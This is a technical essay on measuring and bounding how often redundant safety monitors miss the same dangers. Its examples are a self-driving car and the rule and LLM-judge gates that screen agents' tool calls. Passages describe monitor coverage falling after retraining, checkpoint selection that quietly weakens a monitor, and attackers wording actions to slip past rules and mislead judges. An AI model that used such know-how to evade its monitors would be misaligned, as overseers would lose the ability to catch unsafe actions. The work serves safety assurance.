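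Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity can be expected to bring some increase in reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much and that the benefit for a particular system is hard to evaluate. The two experiments in the table used the same specification and number of inputs, but voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 in one and 3 in the other. An engineer therefore cannot use either factor as an estimate for a new set of monitors.

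## Measuring joint misses with the controller that will be deployed

The benefit of voting varies so much between experiments that engineers have to measure how often their own monitors miss together. They need to measure this on unsafe actions by the controller that will be deployed, because each controller makes its own kinds of mistake. Two monitors may rarely miss together on one controller's unsafe actions but often on another's.

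### The procedure

The engineers run the controller they intend to deploy through scenarios in the proportions they expect in use, and keep every scenario in which it proposes an unsafe action. They present each of these scenarios to every monitor and record all the verdicts. In normal operation, the first alarm may trigger the brake and change the situation the other monitors face, so the engineers disconnect the brake while they record, or replay the scenario.

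Engineers have to determine whether an action was unsafe without relying on the monitors. If they examine only the scenarios with at least one alarm, they will never find a demand that every monitor missed. In a simulator, they can let the controller carry out the action and see whether the car crashes. People usually have to label an agent's tool calls as safe or unsafe.

Suppose 300,000 scenarios with the car produce 3,000 demands, and its three camera monitors have the easy and hard demands described earlier. Typical counts are then:

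| Monitors that missed | Demands |
|---|---|
| None | 2,342 |
| Exactly one | 466 |
| Exactly two | 142 |
| All three | 50 |

Each monitor misses 300 demands, or 10%. The 1-out-of-3 alarm fails to trigger on 50 demands, a rate of 0.0167. The 2-out-of-3 alarm fails on 142 + 50 = 192, a rate of 0.064. The engineers don't need a beta factor or a list of shared causes to calculate these rates, because the counts include the effect of every shared cause in the sample.

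An exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval shows how far chance could have shifted a count. For a count of 50 joint misses, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the miss rate that would produce 50 or fewer with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate that would produce 50 or more with the same probability. The 95% interval is 0.0124 to 0.0219 for the 1-out-of-3 alarm and about 0.056 to 0.073 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm. Multiplying the separate miss rates gives 0.001 and 0.028, each far below the corresponding interval.

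### How many demands it takes

If n independent demands produce no joint miss, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. For the car, multiplying the three monitors' individual miss rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a thousand demands. To show with 95% confidence that the actual rate is no higher, the engineers need 2,995 demands with no joint miss. Each joint miss they observe increases the number of demands they need.

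| Joint misses observed | Demands needed for a 95% upper bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

The monitors have to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of meeting it. If their true joint miss rate is exactly 0.001, they have only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a joint miss. At a true rate of 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

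The demands must also be independent. A video of one near-collision may contain hundreds of frames, but it counts as one demand. If 3,000 recorded demands are really 300 situations with ten near-copies each, the upper bound is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Better controllers produce fewer demands, so the measurement takes more runs. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a neural network learned from the moments when its verified backup took over. The researchers ran the network on its own from the same 1,000 states at several stages of this retraining. The condition for handing control to the backup arose 100 times after the initial training, 43 times after 50,000 updates and 8 times after 71,000. If each occurrence counts as a demand, collecting 3,000 demands takes 30,000 runs with the first version of the network and 375,000 with the last.

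Engineers can avoid this work by measuring the monitors once, on an early controller that makes many mistakes, and multiplying the result by the final controller's lower demand rate, but only if the mix of demands stays the same.

### Coverage that falls as the controller improves

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage changes while the controller learns. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five checkpoints. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program that used LiDAR to track obstacles and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

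Each checkpoint drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the two runs would not have been comparable. Coverage was the share of the original crashes that the monitor prevented.

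| Checkpoint | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

At the base level of traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42% between checkpoints 2 and 5, but the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 24% to 43%. As a result, the crash rate with the monitor barely changed. Averaged over all four traffic levels, it rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage was unchanged would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

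With training, the average rate of crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.449 to 0.244 per km, while the rate of those it could not prevent rose from 0.154 to 0.174. The controller had learned to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, but it had not become better at avoiding the crashes that the monitor could not prevent.

The fall in coverage is too large to be chance. Each traffic level had 600 runs, and even if only 100 of them had ended in a crash for each checkpoint, a drop of 0.19 would be almost three standard errors. The evidence that the complete vehicle became less safe is weaker. The rise from 0.120 to 0.125 at the base level could easily be chance, although the rate with the monitor rose at all four levels.

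Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size. Their car still crashed far too often at the last checkpoint, and all five checkpoints came from one training sequence. The method also excluded accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. They think the experiment shows that a safety argument cannot assume such surprises are rare in real vehicles, but not how common they are.

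In the example of the car with easy and hard demands, this can happen even if the monitors don't change. Suppose retraining cuts the controller's rate of unsafe actions from 0.01 to 0.005 by removing only easy demands. Hard demands then make up 20% of the total instead of 10%, and each monitor's average miss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Top event per million scenarios | Before retraining | Predicted with unchanged coverage | After retraining |
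|---|---|---|---|
| 2-out-of-3 alarm | 649 | 325 | 608 |
| 1-out-of-3 alarm | 177 | 89 | 172 |

A controller that makes half as many mistakes therefore reduces the risk by only 6% or 3%. Removing demands cannot increase the number of accidents, so the vehicle can become less safe, as it did in the simulation, only if the new controller also creates additional demands that the monitors miss.

### Repeating the measurement

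No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with a well-trained controller. The closest recent result is in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), which simulates a vehicle with a shield that uses braking distance to decide when to intervene. When the vehicle's braking force and mass changed but the shield did not, collisions occurred, mostly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions for every combination tested, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. This supports checking a monitor after any change to the system, but it is not evidence about retraining.

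Some monitors become outdated as soon as the network is retrained. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add haze and blur to images of road signs, measure how accurately a particular network reads each degraded set, and train the monitor to recognize the conditions in which that network does badly. In their example, the vehicle drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, slows down between 40% and 70%, and gives up autonomous control below 40%. After retraining, the network may cope with different conditions, so the monitor's training labels no longer apply. Their process therefore includes recreating the monitor, but the old joint counts don't apply to the new controller and monitor.

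Developers can also weaken a monitor without training against it, by choosing the checkpoint that sets off fewer alarms. Suppose one checkpoint produces 1,000 demands, of which the monitor misses 10%, and another produces 900, of which it misses 40%. The second sets off 540 alarms instead of 900, so a developer who prefers fewer alarms will choose it, even though it has 360 missed demands instead of 100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this danger for AI models that learn to hide bad behaviour, but rates it as minor in practice and outweighed by the benefits of monitoring. It also recommends monitors whose errors are uncorrelated with those of the training methods, since a monitor's main purpose is to catch what training failed to remove.

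The number of demands needed in a repeat test depends on the size of the change it has to detect. With about 93 demands from each version of the controller, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57. Detecting a doubling of the joint miss rate from 0.001 to 0.002 with the same reliability takes about 23,500 demands from each version. A small test after each retraining can therefore detect a large fall in one monitor's coverage, but not a gradual increase in rare joint misses.

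### Gates for the actions of language-model agents

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different kinds of monitor miss the same action by an agent that uses tools. The monitors were gates, which approve or stop each proposed action before it runs. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for fixed patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. All five assessed the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

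The rules missed 13.4% of these 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both. In fact 7 actions did, or 1.3% (exact 95% interval 0.5% to 2.6%). For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would predict 1.1%, but 29 actions got past both, or 5.2% (exact 95% interval 3.5% to 7.4%).

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates, the number is

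ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

The two judges are equivalent to ln(0.0518)/ln(0.1054) = 1.32 independent monitors, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. The rules and the judge are equivalent to 2.06, compared with 2 for exact independence. By the same formula, the car's three camera monitors, which miss together with probability 0.01675, are equivalent to 1.78 independent monitors.

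If two gates have the same miss rate and always miss together, the number is 1. With unequal miss rates, the minimum is higher, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two. In the study, a weak set of 50 rules missed 86% of the actions. When it is combined with any judge, the number would be at least 1.83 even if their misses overlapped completely, so the measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are little evidence that the gates miss independently.

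The gates could also refer an action to a human with the verdict "review", but the study had no human reviewer. Yang therefore calculated every result twice, once counting a referral as a catch and once as a miss.

| Combination of gates | Equivalent layers, referral counts as a catch | Equivalent layers, referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
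| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

Five conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses, each time because counting them as catches favoured a judge that often referred actions. This judge referred 47 of the 560 actions and wrongly let 8 others through. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches, the lowest of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. Adding it to the other three judges catches 21 more actions if referrals count, but it blocked only 13 of those and referred the other 8.

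A fault tree needs a separate basic event for the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly approves a fraction r of the referred actions, the judge and the reviewer together miss 8 + 47r of the 560 actions. With r = 0.2, that is about 17 actions, or 3.1%. The two ways of counting correspond to a perfect reviewer (r = 0) and one who approves everything (r = 1).

Improving a gate did not always improve the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. However, the extra rules caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, because the judges already stopped the additional actions that these rules caught. Under independence, the joint miss rate would have fallen by the same proportion, 20%, so the rule layer's Birnbaum importance calculated on that assumption would have overstated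 the benefit of the extra rules.

Multiplying the gates' miss rates was least accurate for all five gates together. With referrals counted as catches, the product is 0.0000036, which predicts 0.002 joint misses in 560 actions. All five gates missed the same two actions, about a thousand times as many as predicted. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is 0.04% to 1.3%, so the factor is uncertain, but even the lower limit is more than a hundred times the product.

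The low overlap between rules and judges is also uncertain. A test for independence was inconclusive for all four pairs, mostly because joint misses were too few. On another team's collection, where every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on two of the three original collections and 53% on the third, which came from a domain they were not written for. Yang also estimated how much of the judges' overlap came from actions that were difficult for all of them, but the estimate ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

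The actions came from collections written for testing, and nobody adapted them to get past the gates. The rates therefore cannot replace a measurement with the agent that will be deployed, and they do not show how well the gates would work against an attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and word it to mislead the judges. The figure of 2.06 equivalent layers gives no assurance that the gates would act almost independently against such an attacker.

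Judges that run on a provider's servers can change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches for one of the four judges, the provider used a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field that recorded the version used. Another judge missed 95 of the 560 actions with one version and 21 with an older one, although differences in how the verdicts were collected may explain part of the gap. Engineers should therefore record the version with every verdict and repeat the measurement whenever the controller or a monitor changes.

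### How estimation errors affect the result

The numbers in a fault tree are estimates, so the calculated probability of the top event also has a standard error. If the errors of the separate estimates are independent, its variance is approximately the sum, over all basic events, of

(Birnbaum importance)² × (variance of the estimate).

Suppose an analyst uses only each monitor's separate miss rate from the 3,000 demands above and assumes the monitors miss independently. The 0.01 for C comes from the same 300,000 scenarios, and the 0.001 for the brake from 10 failures in 10,000 separate tests.

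| Estimate | Standard error | Share of the variance, 2-out-of-3 alarm | Share of the variance, 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of unsafe actions | 0.00018 | 8% | 1% |
| Miss rates of the three monitors | 0.0055 each | 89% | 8% |
| Failure probability of the brake | 0.00032 | 3% | 91% |

The standard error of the estimated top-event probability is 18 in a million with the 2-out-of-3 alarm and 3.3 in a million with the 1-out-of-3 alarm. To reduce it, the analyst should collect more demands for the 2-out-of-3 alarm but test the brake more often for the 1-out-of-3 alarm.

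The formula is accurate here, but it ignores the combined effect of errors in several estimates, which matters when there is little data. If each miss rate came from only 30 demands, the formula would give a variance a quarter too low for the probability that all three monitors miss.

The exact variance is more difficult to calculate than the probability. Take a decision node that tests an event with estimated probability p and variance s². Let a and b be the values at the ends of its two branches. The variance of the node's value is

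s² × [(mean of a − mean of b)² + Var(a − b)] + Var(pa + (1 − p)b).

To evaluate this, the program needs the covariance of a and b as well as their variances, because the two branches often share estimates. In the car's diagram, both branches of M1 depend on the miss rates of monitors 2 and 3 and on the brake, so overestimating monitor 3's miss rate makes the values of both branches too high.

*Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) calculates this covariance for pairs of nodes, from the bottom of the diagram up, and stores each result for reuse. The running time grows with the square of the diagram's size and the square of the number of variables. The car's six nodes form at most 21 pairs, counting each node paired with itself, and the 2,601 nodes of the 51-of-101 vote form about 3.4 million. An earlier version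 worked only for BDDs of networks, but the new one also covers SDDs and structured deterministic circuits.

The method does not extend to free diagrams, which may test components in a different order on each branch. Nakamura and colleagues prove that no fast method exists for these unless P = NP, even though probabilities are easy to calculate from them. The proof gives each variable two uncertain weights, one for true and one for false, and chooses them so that the number of combinations of values satisfying two functions can be calculated from the functions' covariance. Counting these combinations is known to be hard for free diagrams. The weights in the proof do not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities of a failure and its absence.

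The method also assumes that the errors of different estimates are independent. They are correlated when engineers test all the monitors on the same demands, because a sample with unusually many hard demands makes every estimated miss rate too high. For the 2-out-of-3 alarm, accounting for this correlation raises the standard error from 18 to 22 in a million.

The standard error does not include a much larger error, which comes from assuming that the monitors miss independently. The analyst can avoid this assumption by replacing the three monitors with one basic event, "the alarm does not trigger", and estimating its probability from the joint counts.

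| Top event per million scenarios, with standard error | Separate miss rates, multiplied | Joint counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-out-of-3 alarm | 290 ± 18 | 649 ± 46 |
| 1-out-of-3 alarm | 20 ± 3.3 | 177 ± 24 |

Both columns use the same 3,000 demands. The multiplied rates have smaller standard errors, but their 95% interval for the 2-out-of-3 alarm is about 254 to 325, and even the upper end is only half the estimate from the joint counts. More data reduce the remaining error in the joint counts. Halving the standard error for either alarm takes about 12,000 demands, or 1.2 million scenarios with this controller.

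## Bounding the failure probability when the dependence is unknown

Engineers can count joint misses only when every monitor has judged the same demands, and they do not always have such data. Three suppliers may each report a miss rate of 0.1 from their own recordings. If all three rates hold for the deployed controller's demands, they limit how often the monitors miss together but do not determine it exactly. These limits hold for any dependence between the monitors.

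### Limits from single miss rates

The three monitors cannot all miss the same demand more often than any one of them misses, so the probability that all three miss is at most 0.1. It is 0 if each monitor misses a different tenth of the demands. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, or Boole-Fréchet bounds.

For the 2-out-of-3 alarm, the upper limit follows from counting misses. The three monitors produce 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 misses per demand on average, and the vote fails only when at least two of them miss. If the vote fails with probability q, these failures account for an average of at least 2q misses per demand, so 2q ≤ 0.3 and q is at most 0.15.

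To see that 0.15 is possible, start with all three monitors missing the same 10% of demands. Two misses are enough to make the vote fail, so one miss on each of these demands is extra. Moving the extra misses in pairs to other demands makes the vote fail on another 5%. The misses can be arranged so that monitors 1 and 2 miss 5% of demands together, monitors 1 and 3 another 5%, and monitors 2 and 3 a further 5%. Each monitor still misses 10%, but the vote fails on 15%.

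| Share of demands missed by | Misses never overlap | Misses overlap completely | Misses come in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Exactly one | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| All three | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1-out-of-3 alarm fails | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 2-out-of-3 alarm fails | 0 | 10% | 15% |

A 2-out-of-3 alarm can therefore miss more dangers than a single monitor. Larger majority votes have a higher upper bound on the miss probability, 0.167 for five monitors and close to 0.2 for very many. A 1-out-of-n alarm never misses more dangers than its best monitor.

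*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) proves the exact limits for any vote and any miss rates by rearranging misses in this way. The simple count is too pessimistic if one monitor is much worse than the others. With miss rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3, it gives 0.36/2 = 0.18, but the vote fails only if monitor 1 or monitor 2 misses, which happens on at most 6% of demands. When one monitor dominates like this, Salako's formula leaves it out of the sum and lowers the required number of misses by one, which gives 0.06/1 = 0.06.

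The lower limit on the vote's failure probability is 0 unless misses are frequent. If each monitor misses 60% of demands, the vote must fail on at least 40% of them.

### The linear program and pairwise data

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under conditions that are also sums. Hailperin showed how to use one for any Boolean function of events. The car's three monitors have eight joint outcomes on a demand, and the program treats the probability of each as an unknown. The conditions are:

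- no probability is negative, and all eight add up to 1;
- the four outcomes in which monitor 1 misses add up to 0.1, and the same holds for monitors 2 and 3.

The program then maximizes or minimizes the total probability of the outcomes in which the alarm fails. Boros and Lee (2021) note in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* that the limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them is possible under some joint distribution.

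Any further measurement becomes another condition. Suppose tests of two monitors at a time show that every pair misses together with probability 0.0325, as the camera monitors did in the example with easy and hard demands. Let t be the unknown probability that all three miss. All the other outcomes now follow from t:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three miss | t |
| Two particular monitors miss and the third raises an alarm | 0.0325 − t |
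| One particular monitor misses and the other two raise alarms | 0.035 + t |
| All three raise an alarm | 0.7975 − t |

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.0325. The 2-out-of-3 alarm fails with probability 3 × (0.0325 − t) + t = 0.0975 − 2t, which lies between 0.0325 and 0.0975. As t increases, the 1-out-of-3 alarm fails more often and the 2-out-of-3 alarm fails less often. If all three monitors miss whenever two do, t is 0.0325, the worst case for the 1-out-of-3 alarm and the best case for the 2-out-of-3 alarm.

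The next table adds the controller and the brake, assuming that the brake fails independently of the monitors. Dropping that assumption would change each limit by at most about 10 in a million.

| Data available | Top event per million, 1-out-of-3 | Top event per million, 2-out-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single miss rates | 10 to 1,009 | 10 to 1,509 |
| Single and pairwise miss rates | 10 to 335 | 335 to 984 |
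| Single, pairwise and triple miss rates | 177 | 649 |
| Single miss rates, independence assumed | 20 | 290 |

The pairwise data rule out the result of 290 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm. The result of 20 for the 1-out-of-3 alarm is still within the range, even though the pairwise rates show that the monitors are dependent. A result within the range is therefore not evidence that the assumptions behind it are right.

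The pairwise rates are estimates too. If each comes from 3,000 demands, its 95% interval extends up to about 0.039. Using 0.039 instead of 0.0325 raises the upper limit on the vote's failure probability from 0.0975 to 0.117, so an analyst can no longer conclude that the vote fails less often than a single monitor. The analyst can account for this uncertainty by giving the program an interval for each rate instead of an exact value. If no distribution satisfies all the conditions, the measurements are inconsistent with one another, perhaps because they come from different mixes of demands.

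### Keeping the program small

Thirty monitors have only 465 single and pairwise miss rates but more than a billion joint outcomes. Boros and Lee mention two signs that the problem is hard, though they regard neither as definitive proof. Starting with a few outcomes and adding others as needed requires solving, at every step, an optimization problem that is NP-hard in general. Deciding whether the data are consistent also belongs to a family of NP-hard problems.

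In a vote among similar monitors, if all the single miss rates are equal and all the pairwise rates are equal, only the number of misses matters. Ten monitors then need only ten unknowns besides the probability that none misses. An alarm that needs six of ten monitors fails when five or more miss. With single rates of 0.1, its failure probability is at most 10 × 0.1/5 = 0.2. If the pairwise rates are 0.0325, the 45 of them add up to 1.4625, and since five misses make ten pairs, the upper bound falls to 1.4625/10 ≈ 0.146. The lower bound is 0. Independence would give 0.0016, and the model with easy and hard demands gives 0.074.

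Monitors with different miss rates need more unknowns. Prékopa and Gao used the probability that a given monitor misses and exactly k monitors miss in total, for each monitor and each k, which makes 100 unknowns for ten monitors. Boros and Lee found that this smaller program allows impossible combinations. For example, if monitor 1 is one of exactly three that miss, two others must also miss, but the original conditions did not enforce this. Adding conditions that do narrowed the limits on the probability that at least one of ten events occurs. In random tests, the average error fell from 8.8% to 6.5% for the upper limit and from 2.0% to 1.0% for the lower limit. The result applies to the 1-out-of-n alarm, with each monitor's alarm as one of the events.

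*Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events* (2014) reduces the program further by using only each event's own probability and the sum of its pairwise probabilities. For ten events, the program then has 91 unknowns. Bounds calculated from this less detailed data are still valid but may be wider.

The fault tree can also reduce the size of the program. If ten monitors form two groups of five and the analyst can justify treating the groups as independent, two programs with 32 outcomes each can replace one with 1,024. In a tree of AND and OR gates, the top event becomes more likely when either group's failure becomes more likely, so the analyst can enter both groups' upper limits for the worst case and both lower limits for the best.

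### Decision diagrams with unknown probabilities

Sometimes the analyst knows how the failures depend on each other but not how likely some event is. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, handle this case with an ordinary binary decision diagram. They build the diagram with the uncertain variable's probability left free, and choose a value only when they evaluate the diagram. The result is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, from which the analyst reads off the lowest and highest probability of harm.

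Suppose the share of hard demands may be anywhere between 5% and 20%, instead of the 10% used so far, and the miss rates within each class are unchanged. The top event's probability is linear in this share, so its minimum and maximum occur at 5% and 20%. Evaluating it at both values gives a range of 366 to 1,216 in a million for the 2-out-of-3 alarm and 94 to 343 in a million for the 1-out-of-3 alarm. With k free variables, an exact calculation takes 2^k evaluations of the same diagram. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that finding tight bounds is #P-hard in general. But for a tree of AND and OR gates whose only unknowns are failure probabilities, two evaluations are enough, one with every unknown at its lowest value and one with every unknown at its highest.

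They also offer two faster methods, which err in opposite directions. One evaluates the diagram once with intervals in place of numbers. Its range includes every possible value but can be too wide, because the calculation doesn't require the probabilities of an event and its absence to add up to 1. In the example with hard demands, if the diagram tests the free variable first, this method gives 0 to 1,582 in a million for the 2-out-of-3 alarm instead of 366 to 1,216. The other method searches for the extremes by following the slope of the result. It can stop too early and report a range that is too narrow, and in their test it remained accurate only up to seven free variables. A safety argument can rely on an upper limit from the interval method, but not on one from the search alone.

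None of these methods covers every possible dependence between the monitors. Liell-Cock and Staton name each unknown, and unknowns with different names do not influence each other. An analyst who enters three separate intervals for the miss rates still assumes that the monitors miss independently once those rates are fixed, whereas the linear program does not require that assumption.

### Three layers around a language-model agent

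Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply probability bounds to agents. Their example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and rules, an operational layer checks that the robot may act in its current surroundings, and a functional layer controls speed, force and distance while it moves. They argue that no single layer can do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

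The layers are in series, so they do not back each other up as redundant monitors do. Bensalem and colleagues assume success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which they call illustrative but chose with published results in mind. If no two layers ever fail together, the probability that some layer fails is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, and the system is safe with probability 0.77, the Fréchet lower bound. The upper bound is 0.90, the success probability of the weakest layer.

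Their next formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, and presents the result, 0.83, as a better lower bound. Inclusion-exclusion shows that it is an upper bound:

P(safe) = 1 − (sum of single failures) + (sum of pairwise failures) − (triple failure).

Leaving out the last term can only make the result too high. The error is visible in the paper's own exact calculation, which uses a triple failure probability of 0.004 and gives 0.826. The linear program gives a success probability between 0.81 and 0.83. A correct lower bound adds only enough pairs to connect the layers without forming a loop, which here means two of the three, giving 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.81. This is the Hunter-Worsley bound, which *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020) connects to the linear program.

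The last formula multiplies the first layer's success probability by the conditional success probabilities of the other two. This is exact without assuming independence, as is multiplying by C in the car's diagram. But the values entered are inconsistent with the other inputs.

| Quantity | Value in the paper | Value implied by the failure rates, pairs of 0.02 and a triple of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
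| Operational layer succeeds, given that the user layer does | 0.94 | 0.916 |
| Functional layer succeeds, given that both others do | 0.96 | 0.949 |
| System is safe | 0.857 | 0.826 |

The value of 0.94 would be right only if the user and operational layers failed together with probability 0.043, not 0.02. The value of 0.857 is possible under some other dependence between the layers, but 0.857 and 0.826 cannot both hold for the same system.

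If each layer's own failure rate is fixed, a higher rate of joint failure lowers the real risk, because the same failures spoil fewer runs. Raising every pairwise rate from 0.02 to 0.03 moves the possible range for the success probability from 0.81–0.83 to 0.83–0.85. The second formula gives 0.86, which is again too high. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a higher rate of joint failure makes this formula look better while the real risk grows. The warning would be right if the shared failures were added to the existing ones. For redundant monitors, more overlap raises the risk, so an analyst has to know whether the parts are in series or in parallel before calling an independence assumption cautious.

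The conditional formula is still a sensible target for measurement. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this measurement is difficult because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones and the layers may share a language model. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplying two failure probabilities is safe in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and certain to fail sometimes, while channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults and so never fail. The idea arose from Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a program of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

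Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it fails on at least one possible demand. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. A failure of A may show that the demand is hard, but it is no evidence of a fault in B. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

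The system's failure probability is at most pA × pB. The third step of the derivation does not hold for two channels that both fail sometimes, because a hard demand makes both failures more likely.

An assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and doubts about one may go with doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby see only one plausible reason for this, a fault common to both channels such as a misunderstood requirement. They give such a fault its own probability, G, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

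G + (1 − G) × pA × pB.

They consider 10⁻⁵ attainable for G and 10⁻³ for each of the other two, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would hardly help, since G alone contributes 10⁻⁵. For this reason, British assessors often reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

Suppose we add a simple braking-distance check to the car's three learned monitors, and any of the four can trigger the brake. The analyst assumes the worst dependence between the learned monitors, so pA is 0.1. With invented values of 0.01 for pB and 0.0001 for G, the alarm fails on at most 0.11% of demands. Including the brake, the top event has a probability of about 21 in a million, close to the 20 in a million that three independent monitors would achieve.

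That figure is an average over what the analyst does not know. If the check is perfect and there is no common fault, the true rate is 10 in a million, all from the brake. If the check is imperfect, the rate may be as high as 1,009 in a million, and every car with the same software has the same fault. The check counts as perfect only if it handles every demand, so a braking-distance check that works flawlessly but ignores unsafe lane changes is imperfect.

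#### False alarms

The argument also works with the controller as the complex channel and a simple monitor watching it. Littlewood and Rushby derive two bounds:

- The rate of missed dangers is at most the rate from shared causes, plus the controller's rate of unsafe actions times the probability that the monitor can miss one.
- The rate of false alarms is at most the rate from shared causes, plus an imperfect monitor's false-alarm rate times the probability that the monitor can raise a false alarm.

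The second bound is harder to make small, because safe scenarios are far more common than demands. If a false alarm has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻³ for missed dangers. Tests that show a low false-alarm rate can relax this requirement.

In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it reset the connection, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Even a perfect implementation of that specification would have done the same. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use "perfect" only for the implementation and estimate separately how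 often the monitored property misrepresents the real situation.

#### Evidence for perfection

Testing cannot establish perfection, since a million demands without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about three in a million. A single failure disproves perfection, so a learned monitor that has missed even one demand cannot serve as channel B.

Littlewood and Rushby would accept a small, simple program with a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program satisfies it, and extensive tests without a failure. They then ask how the proof could mislead:

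| Weakness | Evidence against it | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement itself is wrong | Review of the safety case | Part of G |
| The formal specification does not express the requirement | Attempts to prove consequences that should and should not follow | Most of the 10⁻³, shared with the next row |
| The proof covers a model and not the code that runs | Tests generated from the specification and run on the real computer | See above |
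| The proof software accepts a false proof | A small trusted core or an independent checker | 10⁻⁴ |

These probabilities are an expert's judgement, not measured frequencies. The argument does not cover hardware faults, so a failed sensor or computer still needs its own basic event.

### Choosing between an estimate, a bound and more tests

The analyst should first calculate the range of top-event probabilities that the available data allow and compare it with the highest acceptable probability. If the upper limit is acceptable, the analyst can use it without assuming anything about dependence. If even the lower limit is too high, the design has to change. Measuring more joint misses is worthwhile only if the highest acceptable probability lies between the two limits.

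| Highest acceptable value per million | 1-out-of-3 alarm | 2-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Accept on single miss rates (at most 1,009) | Accept on pairwise rates (at most 984) |
| 500 | Accept on pairwise rates (at most 335) | Pairwise rates undecided, joint counts give 649: reject |
| 100 | Pairwise rates undecided, joint counts give 177: reject | Reject on pairwise rates (at least 335) |
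| 5 | Reject, since the brake alone causes 10 | Reject, since the brake alone causes 10 |

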